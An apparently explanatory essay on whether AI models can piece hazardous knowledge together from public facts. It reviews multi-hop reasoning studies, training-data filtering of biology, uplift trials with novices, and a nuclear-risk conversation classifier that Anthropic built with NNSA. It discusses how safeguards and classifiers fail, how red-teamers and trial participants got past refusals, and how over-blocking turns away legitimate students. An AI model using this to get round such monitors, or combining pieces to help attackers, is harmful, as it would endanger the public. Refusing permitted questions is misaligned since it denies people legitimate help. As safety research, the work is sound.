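Other researchers have tested models on a simpler problem, joining just two facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and, in a separate document, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned each fact, and when asked where Russ's spouse was born, they did well if they could write out the steps but no better than chance if they had to answer immediately.

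The models could combine the two facts without writing out their reasoning if both appeared in the same training document or the same prompt. This barely counts as assembling a mosaic, because someone had already put the facts together. But the models also succeeded about 20 percent of the time when one fact was new and the other, such as who created a programming language, came from their original training. This result matters more for filtering, because new facts are often about familiar things.

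In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch to find out why models fail to join two facts. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. In the Russ example, the lower layers would identify the spouse as Hay, and the upper layers would then have to look up her birthplace. In the small model, the upper layers had mostly learned to turn a finished answer into output. They could do the lookup only for facts that had already served as a second step in practice questions. The model joined facts substantially better when the result was sent through the same layers again, a design known as looping.

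*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) found that looping alone was not enough. The looped and standard models both answered almost no questions whose linking item had never appeared in a practice question. Zhang and Chen's own design answered nearly all of these questions when they trained it only on the answers. When they trained it to predict every word, as developers train language models, its accuracy rose and then declined. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that models need a lot of training data to learn to combine facts this way.

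The newest commercial models are much better at combining facts without writing out the steps. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) tested two OpenAI models this way on 24 questions. For one question, the models had to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. GPT-6 Astra answered it correctly every time, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 30 percent of the time. When Subramani replaced "Belgrade" with a description that took three more steps to resolve, starting from Einstein's birthplace, Astra's score fell to 20 percent and Sol's to zero. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. The test was informal, and nobody had removed any of the facts from the models' training data.

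Models' failures to reason without writing out their steps give little protection against misuse, because a user can let the model write them out. The design of the tests is more reassuring, because all these questions spell out the path from one fact to the next, whereas a model assembling a mosaic would have to find the path itself, as the Livermore physicists had to.

A model may also fill a gap wrongly. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that true inferences and invented facts came from the same mechanism in five models. The models associated ideas they had learned together, which led to a correct conclusion when one idea caused the other and a false one when it did not. A user who asks for the missing fact may get a confident answer whether or not it is true.

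### Removing hazardous biology from the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering by training several models from scratch, some on the full data and others on a filtered version. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for dangerous biological knowledge.

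The filter searched over 400 million documents for about 6,000 technical terms, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, the research group that led the work. It flagged any document containing at least two of the terms. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document, or about one in twelve overall. In a milder version, for the last phase of training, they used a classifier to check the flagged documents and restored roughly half of them. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

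Filtering the training data worked well on the test. Models trained on the filtered data did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. On ordinary multiple-choice questions they did worse than the model trained on unfiltered data, though some earlier safeguards lowered those scores further. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models also resisted learning the relevant biology when O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on about 300 million tokens of it, more than ten times what the best earlier safeguards had withstood. Further training on unrelated text, which quickly undid another safeguard, made no difference. The researchers admit that 300 million tokens is not very much in absolute terms, and they expect collecting good specialist text to be a bigger obstacle than the cost of computing.

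More than 90% of the documents stayed in the training data, yet the models could not answer simple questions about the removed material. This is evidence against easy reconstruction, but it comes from weak models. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model answered about half the benchmark correctly, and they tested for immediate answers to single questions. Models like these would probably fail to reconstruct almost anything that took several steps.

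When other teams removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering may work better on technical facts because they are precise and appear in only a few documents, whereas rudeness doesn't depend on any particular document. If they are right, filtering should work well when few documents bear on a fact and badly when many contain indirect evidence of it, as in the city experiment.

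### What developers have reported

By August 2025 several AI companies had mentioned filtering harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues complained that none had said precisely what it removed or how it judged success. Anthropic's Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) published some figures that month in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a small classifier to score documents for information about CBRN weapons, removed those that scored highest, and trained pairs of models, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data.

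After filtering, accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Random guessing would score 25 percent, so the filter removed a third of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point lead over guessing. Scores on general knowledge, coding and ordinary science did not drop significantly. But neither model scored far above guessing on the hazardous questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology part of the same benchmark, so they excluded questions that models could answer from the answer choices alone.

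Chen and colleagues also tried using a larger model as a second check. It had been their best classifier at recognising harmful sample documents, but the filter that included it slightly raised the hazardous score instead of lowering it. They suspect that the samples, which an AI model had written, did not resemble real training text. A high classifier score therefore doesn't guarantee that a filter works, and a developer has to train a model to find out.

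Some developers still filter training data for other kinds of content. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work.

### When the documents are in front of the model

A filter controls what a model learns in training, but a model can also assemble a mosaic from documents it reads during use. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) notes that a model answering from memory has only what it absorbed in training, while a model with documents can usually search and reason for as long as needed. The agent that identified Hacker News users worked from documents in this way.

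O'Brien and colleagues tested models trained on filtered data with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. They could not recall the information, but they had learned enough English and general science to understand it. A different safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful topics, made it harder for models to use information in the prompt, though no defence in the study resisted every attack.

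The researchers add that search may give limited uplift in such cases, because a person could search for the same document. This argument is persuasive when one document contains the whole answer, as each abstract did, but less so for a mosaic, where the user has to know which twenty of a thousand documents to keep and how they fit together. The test with abstracts measured reading, and a filtered model's ability to assemble an answer from many papers is still largely unknown.

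Small models are often bad at combining facts, even when all the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on a puzzle of seven short sentences about people's birth years. The best models, with 8 billion parameters, got about half the answers right, compared with a third for guessing, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, also found that irrelevant statements pushed language models towards random guessing. But when they trained a tiny model on such puzzles, it guessed for a long time and then abruptly reached 100 percent accuracy, so training can overcome distraction.

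A company that runs a closed model can monitor what users ask and what the model searches for. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could also train the model on filtered data and give only trusted users access to a database of the sensitive material. Neither measure helps with an open-weight model that someone runs on their own computer. The remaining options in that case include limiting access to the documents themselves, as some scientists propose for certain datasets.

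### Does general science give the answer away?

The main objection to filtering is that a model might infer the removed facts from what remains, and removing documents more thoroughly would not answer it. A dangerous fact about chemistry or physics follows from the rest of the science, and people found many such facts by reasoning from what was already known. The Livermore physicists did much the same when they designed a bomb from published sources. A model good enough at science to be useful might do so too, using the abilities that make it useful. Its developer could prevent this for certain only by removing so much science, or so much reasoning ability, that nobody would want the model.

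But it took them years, and current models may not reconstruct such things reliably. If a conclusion needed three hidden facts, and a model inferred each independently at the 56 percent rate from the city task, it would get all three right about 18 percent of the time. The user would also have to recognise the right version among the wrong ones.

The best evidence for this reply is *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual words or parts of words instead of whole documents. Filtering worked better on larger models, which is the opposite of what one would expect if larger models were good at inferring what was removed.

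But the reply describes present models, and some of its evidence is already old. GPT-3.5 had to guess the city without reasoning in writing, whereas a current model could write out its inferences, do calculations and check its inferences against each other. Astra's results suggest that even silent reasoning can improve a great deal from one model to the next. For now, filtering probably makes a model much less useful to a novice, who can't tell a good reconstruction from a bad one. It is less likely to stop an expert who can correct the model as it goes.

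### A test with sundials

Researchers could test how much a model can infer about removed material without using anything dangerous. For example, they could remove every document about sundials from a model's training data, leave in astronomy and geometry, and then ask the trained model to design an instrument that tells the time by a shadow. The pointer of a sundial has to tilt at an angle equal to the local latitude, and the hour lines are unevenly spaced. Both facts follow from how the Earth turns, and anyone can check the model's answers.

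Researchers who removed sundials from a model's training data to test whether it could infer them would first have to show that no information about sundials remained. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that early language models sometimes had knowledge that was seemingly absent from their training data, and that unwanted text often appears inside otherwise harmless documents. If the filter missed a single paragraph in a gardening manual, the model could seem to have inferred what it had actually read. Yang, Kassner and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* by excluding questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

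A correct design would still not prove that the model had inferred it from astronomy. Testing that would take a comparison like the one in a study of how models learn grammatical patterns. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) filters out the sentences that show a pattern directly, then finds the 60,000 remaining sentences that most influence what the model learns about it. It retrains one model without those sentences and another without an equal number of other sentences, and compares the two. In the sundial test, if the model inferred the design from astronomy, a model retrained without the relevant astronomy as well should fail where the first filtered model succeeded.

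The score should count wrong designs as well as right ones, because a model that produces one good sundial design among fifty plausible ones leaves most of the work to the user. It should also be based on open-ended answers rather than multiple-choice ones. When O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false biology, the models' scores on the hazardous questions often rose, probably because the models got better at guessing what a biology answer looks like.

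The researchers would have to repeat the test on models of several sizes, with and without written reasoning, to learn much about future models. Search would have to be off so that the model could not look up a sundial. If success rose steeply with size, developers would have reason to expect filtering to stop working at some point, and could estimate when. Failure by even the largest model would be reassuring about sundials, but less so about a fact with more hints left in the data. The most useful result would be a measure of how many hints a model needs, because a developer could then look for dangerous facts with more hints than that.

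## Trials of AI help for novices in biology

A model that can fill in facts its developer removed adds to the danger only if someone can do more with it than without it. Researchers have measured this difference, called uplift, mostly in biology. Aum Shinrikyo's failure in that field does not show how much further the group would have got with better advice. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, asks whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory tasks they "could not otherwise perform".

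To measure how much a model helps novices, a trial has to compare people who have the model and the internet with people who have only the internet. The pieces of a mosaic are public, so both groups can reach them, and a difference between the groups shows how much the model helps people find, choose and connect them. If 60 percent of the people with a model produce a sound answer and 50 percent of those with only the internet do too, the model has made the difference for about one person in ten, far fewer than the 60 percent alone might suggest. Researchers also need to assign people to the groups at random, because those who would choose to use a model may be better at the task anyway. And they have to keep AI out of the internet group, which takes some effort now that search engines display AI-written summaries.

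### From exam questions to the laboratory

In the cheapest tests, a person or a model answers questions about biology. In others, people write plans for experts to grade, or do biological tasks that need only a computer. In the most realistic tests, which are also by far the slowest, people work in a laboratory. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether models refuse dangerous requests, places the Virology Capabilities Test one step closer to the laboratory than tests of plain knowledge, because the virology questions are about experiments that have gone wrong.

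SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, released that test in 2025. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that about three dozen leading virologists averaged 22 percent on the parts they took, while the latest models score between 55 and 61 percent. The experts' score looks worse than it is because the marking is strict. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) explains that each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every true one. Someone with a 75 percent chance of judging each statement correctly would get only about 24 percent of five-statement questions right.

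The marking is equally strict for models, so their lead over the experts is real. That lead is weaker evidence about laboratory work, where beginners have to spot the problem themselves. Developers may also drop questions that require images, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* did with 172 of the 279 in its version of the test. The report notes that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and measures practical knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

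A model's score depends a good deal on how much help the question provides. *LABBench2* (2026) describes a harder version of an older set of biology tests. Models have to write their own answers, as a novice planning an experiment would, instead of choosing from a list, and they often have to find or read the relevant file. Every model did worse on the harder version, by between 26 and 46 percentage points.

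### Written plans

In early 2024 RAND published a trial in which teams planned a biological attack on paper. All the teams had the internet, and some, chosen at random, also had a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that there were 15 teams and that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 64 percent of the time. With only 15 teams, though, RAND could have detected only a very large effect.

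OpenAI published a bigger trial around the same time, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. It compared people using GPT-4 and the internet with people using the internet alone. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 added 0.88 points to the biologists' scores and 0.25 to the students'. Neither gain was statistically significant. If the difference between the two gains was real, the people who already knew the subject benefited more from the model. A trial of novices alone cannot detect this.

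*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the available studies did not support popular concerns about AI and biological weapons. That was a fair description of the published results, but a small trial that finds no significant effect is weak evidence that there is none. The usual objection is that models have advanced since, and RAND's trial did use models from the summer of 2023. The paper's other main point, that researchers should test these claims more rigorously, has held up better than its conclusion.

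Anthropic got a very different result in 2025, in a trial it ran before releasing Claude Opus 4. Participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the internet alone scored 25 percent on average, and those with the model scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic reported a margin of 13 points either way on both averages, so the ranges do not overlap. Zhang and colleagues say that this trial contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model under stricter safeguards, but they also criticize earlier uplift studies for having as few as eight to ten participants. Anthropic was also testing its own product, although its commercial interest was in a low score, which gave it little reason to exaggerate the result.

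Amazon and a consultancy, Nemesys Insights, ran by far the largest trial of written plans. Gupta and colleagues asked 527 people with limited technical education to plan attacks with one of the four CBRN weapon classes. Some used only the internet, some used an unreleased model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model on a second day. Experts then graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

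The researchers decided in advance that, to count as giving material uplift, the model had to raise a score by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. It did so only for radiological weapons. Amazon then changed the model and its filters, and reports that the new version no longer crossed the threshold. The model gave no material uplift in biology, where experts rated its instructions as good as an expert's in only 19 percent of cases, compared with 69 percent in chemistry.

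The model may still have helped in biology, because a gain of 8 points on a 100-point scale would be too small to count, however certain it was. The result is also hard to compare with Anthropic's, because the companies used different models, participants and scoring. Both trials are limited because nobody could ethically carry out the plans. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that experts' estimates of how likely a plan is to work are projections. A grader can see that a plan omits a step, but can't tell whether its writer would have noticed and corrected the omission in the laboratory.

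### Novices at a computer

Computer-based tasks avoid some of this guesswork because they have correct answers. Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, from subjects such as English and philosophy, spent two months answering questions, sometimes with AI models and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and most of them did a single longer task. The models dated from mid-2025 or earlier, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. These are some of the average scores, as percentages:

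| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 |
| Design of DNA fragments | 16.7 | 77.8 | not given |
| Virology design task, key paper supplied | 58.2 | 53.4 | not given |

Novices with models were right roughly 3.4 times as often as novices without them, with adjusted accuracies of just over 17 percent and about 5 percent. The headline finding was that they were 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats that wording. But the interval given with that figure, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer in the two groups. The effect is still large, and even the bottom of the interval is well above one.

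The last row of the table matters most for mosaic risk. In that task, the researchers gave all the novices the published paper describing the relevant system, and the models provided no advantage. Zhang and colleagues suspect that supplying the paper changed the task from searching the literature to reading. If so, much of the models' help in the other tasks was in finding and selecting sources, which the Livermore physicists had to do themselves. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the researchers also accidentally omitted part of the instructions, and some of the models refused to help with the task.

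The novices overestimated their own accuracy. When they said they were completely certain, those with models averaged about 45 percent accuracy and those without averaged about 35 percent. Models made them more accurate and more confident, but novices who are usually wrong when they feel certain will waste a lot of time and materials in a laboratory.

On several tests, the novices would have done better by copying the model's answer. In molecular biology, the best model scored 49 percent alone, experts scored 33 percent, and novices with models scored 25 percent. But on the hardest general questions, novices working with models beat the models alone. Differences in time also affect the comparisons with experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question in Zhang and colleagues' trial, while novices could take much longer.

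*ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests models on biological tasks that need programming, gave its experts more time. It paid biologists $200 a task to attempt the same work without AI in up to five hours. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that models outperformed the median expert on three kinds of task, including laboratory automation. Writing instructions for a laboratory robot is very different from explaining to a beginner why her cells have died, but the robot does work that would otherwise depend on the beginner's manual skill.

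Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 percent of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Their conclusion that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use overstates the result, because participants were answering test questions, many of which a student or vaccine researcher might reasonably ask, and not asking for help with an attack. Still, the finding suggests that a model that refuses openly malicious requests may help with the separate pieces of an attack.

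### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The best evidence on practical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers' organisation, the non-profit Active Site, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. All of them spent four hours learning to use AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests were off.

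The participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks together represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes. The researchers stated what each task should achieve but not how to do it, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The trial therefore tested their ability to assemble public information as well as their manual skill. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

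Four people with models (5.2 percent) and five people with only the internet (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence. More people in the model group succeeded at four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the internet group (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, that difference was significant, at 79.7 against 62.5 percent. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. But excluding people who dropped out can distort a comparison if having a model affects who drops out.

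Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group was ahead at 21 of them. These leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four. They still suggest that models helped people start tasks and get further in them, even if few people finished. In a longer trial, some of that progress might have led to completed tasks.

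The nine people who finished also relied on the researchers for a fully equipped laboratory and materials. Participants never had to combine the tasks into one continuous process. Hong and colleagues say that some tasks, particularly DNA assembly, were simpler than in real laboratories, and that nobody should conclude that the participants could have set up a laboratory on their own.

### Why nine completions settle so little

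The completion rate was slightly lower with a model than without one, but the order would have been reversed if one more person with a model had succeeded and one fewer without. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the rate with a model to the rate without runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

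The researchers had expected many more people to finish, and planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group would complete the core sequence. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong records in forecasting, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The respondents' forecasts were also too high. Hong and colleagues give them as 12 percent without models and 27 percent with them.

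With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If models doubled the odds of completing the sequence, the success rate would rise from 6.6 to about 12 percent. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size, and a 73 percent chance if models tripled the odds.

The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is about an 85 percent probability that AI helps at all. The 1.42 figure is the best single estimate from the trial, but the researchers chose the method after they had seen how few people finished, and the interval includes both no effect and a moderate reduction in success.

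The upper end of the interval is more informative. Hong and colleagues say that the trial probably rules out an average effect larger than 2.6-fold on a single task, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025. Those models did not turn beginners into competent virologists, as some people had expected. But the interval includes the 2.5-fold gain that Anthropic found in written plans, and both trials included Claude Opus 4. The trials measured different things, so the laboratory trial does not refute Anthropic's result. It shows that a better plan does not necessarily mean a proportionate increase in what a novice can do.

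### Unskilled hands or wrong advice?

The argument from tacit knowledge is that models helped so little because text cannot teach manual skill. Some of the participants' results and opinions fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what a technique looks like. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The model group found the models less helpful in the eighth week than in the second, while the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped.

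Another possibility is that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, told the Hindustan Times that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the model group's conversations and notebooks from the DNA assembly task. Before doing any practical work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which a person can do entirely on a computer.

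The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several things, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted 29 people who used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Of these, 12 succeeded (41 percent, compared with 16 percent of the whole model group) and 17 failed despite choosing correctly. The other 31 failed because they used the wrong materials or method, a choice that needed no manual skill.

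If everyone who requested materials had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those who chose wrongly might have failed at the practical stage anyway. They examined only the model group, so their count cannot show whether people with the internet alone chose any better. It does show that the barrier in this task was often selecting and connecting information rather than laboratory technique.

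That makes the trial less reassuring about newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues, of SecureBio and RAND, report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and give better answers to badly worded questions. Correcting a model's advice is much easier than teaching a person manual lab skills. If wrong advice was the main reason for the weak result, a trial with current models could find a considerably larger effect.

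In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio's Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak warn against treating inexperience in the laboratory as a security measure. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The cell-growing results give them some support, because more than half of the internet group learned a technique that people traditionally learn from a mentor. But only one person in fifteen in that group completed the whole core sequence of difficult techniques within eight weeks, even with a laboratory and materials provided.

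### What developers have concluded

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 without waiting for the laboratory evidence. The Hindustan Times reports that they did so because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons. This is a much lower standard than showing that models do help. A company using that standard could read Hong and colleagues' interval as a reason for safeguards, while a sceptic could read it as a failure to find any effect.

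Anthropic now sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help with known weapons for people with basic technical training. CB-2 covers novel weapons, which could do far more damage and would normally take a skilled team. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Outsiders cannot easily check where the company drew the line between significant help and help that would cross CB-2.

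The trials with novices provide little evidence about CB-2. A group with trained biologists already has the practical skills that Active Site's participants lacked, and it is better able to notice when a model is wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to bridge gaps between disciplines, while experts in the relevant field would mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, also from 2026, reports that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on written plans with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone, although none of the plans was fully workable. No public laboratory trial seems to have tested such biologists.

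Outside evidence supports the developers' caution more than their exact thresholds. SecureBio built the virology test that influenced the developers. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. Both findings concern what models can write. Anthropic itself judged that Mythos 5 stayed below CB-2, and the trial of Mythos Preview was also its own. Amazon's result is more independent because Nemesys Insights helped design and run the study, though Amazon staff were among its authors. Even the Active Site trial received some funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

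As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. A conclusive trial would be expensive. If 6.6 percent of people succeed without a model, researchers who want a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success would need roughly 440 people in each group, almost six times as many as Active Site had. The results would also go out of date quickly. Active Site finished its trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. Researchers could use smaller groups if they gave participants more time or recruited people with some experience, because more would finish.

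Britain may have the money for such work. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the country has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The government is contributing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. As much as two-thirds of the funding could therefore come from companies whose models the lab would have reason to test.

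## The nuclear risk classifier built by Anthropic and the US nuclear agency

Researchers who test AI models on biology can usually check the answers themselves, because most of the correct answers are in published science. The information needed to check answers about nuclear weapons is secret. If a model combines several public facts into a conclusion about weapon design, a company whose staff have no security clearances cannot tell whether the conclusion is right or whether it matters. Officials with clearances can tell, but the law prohibits them from telling the company.

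Experts sometimes cannot even say whether a design would work. The U.S. Department of Energy's *RD/FRD Indicators* (2026), a booklet for officials who review documents at other agencies, warns that an American expert's analysis of a foreign nuclear programme could reveal American technology, and that "a simple statement on the viability of the design would be enough." An expert who told an AI company that its model's answer would never work might give away a secret in the same way. The Livermore laboratory had a similar worry in 1964, when it let its staff answer the physicists only in writing.

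The booklet also gives examples of harmless facts that become sensitive when combined. The department has declassified everything about the design and operation of commercial reactors, but a document that compares them with the reactors in navy ships may still reveal secrets. The presence of a missile is not classified, but it can imply the presence of its warhead, which usually is classified. The department considers these implications so subtle that only its own experienced staff should judge them. An AI company would have to judge them without knowing the secrets. It could not rely on data filtering either, because it would not know which documents to remove.

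### A list that officials could share

Anthropic began working on this problem in April 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the US nuclear stockpile. For a year, NNSA staff red-teamed Anthropic's model Claude in a secure environment, putting hostile questions to it to find out what it would reveal. A secure environment lets a tester with a clearance compare a model's answers with classified information without passing any of it to the company. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the partners had also been looking for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments.

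NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may be about developing nuclear weapons rather than about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see, so officials could share their judgement about which questions matter without revealing the answers. Anthropic's staff used the list to build a classifier, an automated system that labels conversations as worrying or harmless as they happen.

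A broad indicator, such as any mention of plutonium, would reveal nothing sensit
but would flag a great many students. Making the indicators more precise would flag fewer students, but it would also show anyone who read the list exactly what worries officials, which is presumably why the Livermore bibliography is still secret. Anthropic offered its approach to other AI companies through the Frontier Model Forum, but its public announcement did not include the list, so outsiders cannot judge how precise the indicators are.

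The classifier can identify a worrying subject much more easily than a worrying person. Its only input is the conversation, and a curious teenager and a spy may ask the same question. Axios overstated the classifier's ability when it said it could tell a scientist asking about reactors from a spy looking for weapons secrets.

### More than 300 invented conversations

The partners had trouble testing the classifier because NNSA had to keep some information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. They used synthetic conversations instead, which Anthropic generated from example prompts supplied by NNSA. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the number of conversations as more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, NNSA checked the labels against the expected ones, and Anthropic refined the system and repeated the cycle.

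In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had detected 94.8 percent of the worrying conversations in its test and had raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were right. Since every error was a missed worrying conversation, the missed conversations were 3.8 percent of the whole test and 5.2 percent of the worrying conversations. Worrying conversations therefore made up about 73 percent of the test (3.8 ÷ 5.2). If the test had 300 conversations, about 219 were worrying and 81 were innocent, and the classifier missed about 11.

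The classifier's perfect score on 81 innocent conversations is limited evidence of a low false-alarm rate. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7 percent of innocent conversations would still have about a one in twenty chance of clearing all 81. The test was also fairly easy. Anthropic acknowledged that the synthetic conversations were clear examples of harmful or benign exchanges, and it called the results preliminary. It did not say whether it had already used the conversations behind the final scores to improve the classifier.

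### When nearly everyone is innocent

The share of worrying conversations in the test was far higher than it would be among real users, which greatly affects how likely a flagged conversation is to be worrying. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 chatbot conversations about nuclear subjects are worrying. These numbers are invented, and the true share may well be lower. The table uses the detection rate from Anthropic's test and three possible false-alarm rates.

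| False-alarm rate | Innocent conversations flagged | Worrying conversations flagged | Share of flags that are worrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 percent | 3,696 | 95 | 1 in 40 |
| 1 percent | 999 | 95 | about 1 in 12 |
| 0.1 percent | 100 | 95 | about 1 in 2 |

Anthropic's test results are consistent with all three rates. To show with reasonable confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent, the company would need to test about 3,000 innocent conversations without a false alarm, 37 times as many as the test seems to have contained. Most of the news coverage led with the overall accuracy of 96 percent, which is even less informative because, in this example, a classifier that labelled every conversation innocent would be right 99.9 percent of the time and catch nobody.

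The harm from false alarms depends on what a flag triggers. If a flag only prompts a second check, a false alarm rate of 3.7 percent wastes some effort. If a flag blocks the answer, the classifier turns away thousands of people with legitimate questions, including the nuclear engineering students whom Anthropic said it did not want to refuse.

Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic and soon found false alarms. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together and so has context the classifier lacks, correctly identified them as harmless. Anthropic had taken the absence of false positives in the test to suggest that the system would not flag legitimate discussions, but that result did not hold for real users.

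The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This made the test fairer, but their prompts were deliberately worrying, so the result provides little evidence of how well the classifier detects subtler ones. Anthropic concluded that the classifier worked well on real traffic, but did not report how many false alarms it raised or how many worrying conversations came from people other than its own staff.

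### How the Energy Department points to secrets

The Energy Department faces a similar problem inside the government. Reviewers at other agencies decide whether to release old classified documents, and some contain nuclear secrets that the reviewers are not trained to recognise. A department booklet lists subject areas and hundreds of words and phrases for them to look for. It identifies topics that may be classified but, in the department's words, "will not help you determine what is and what isn't classified".

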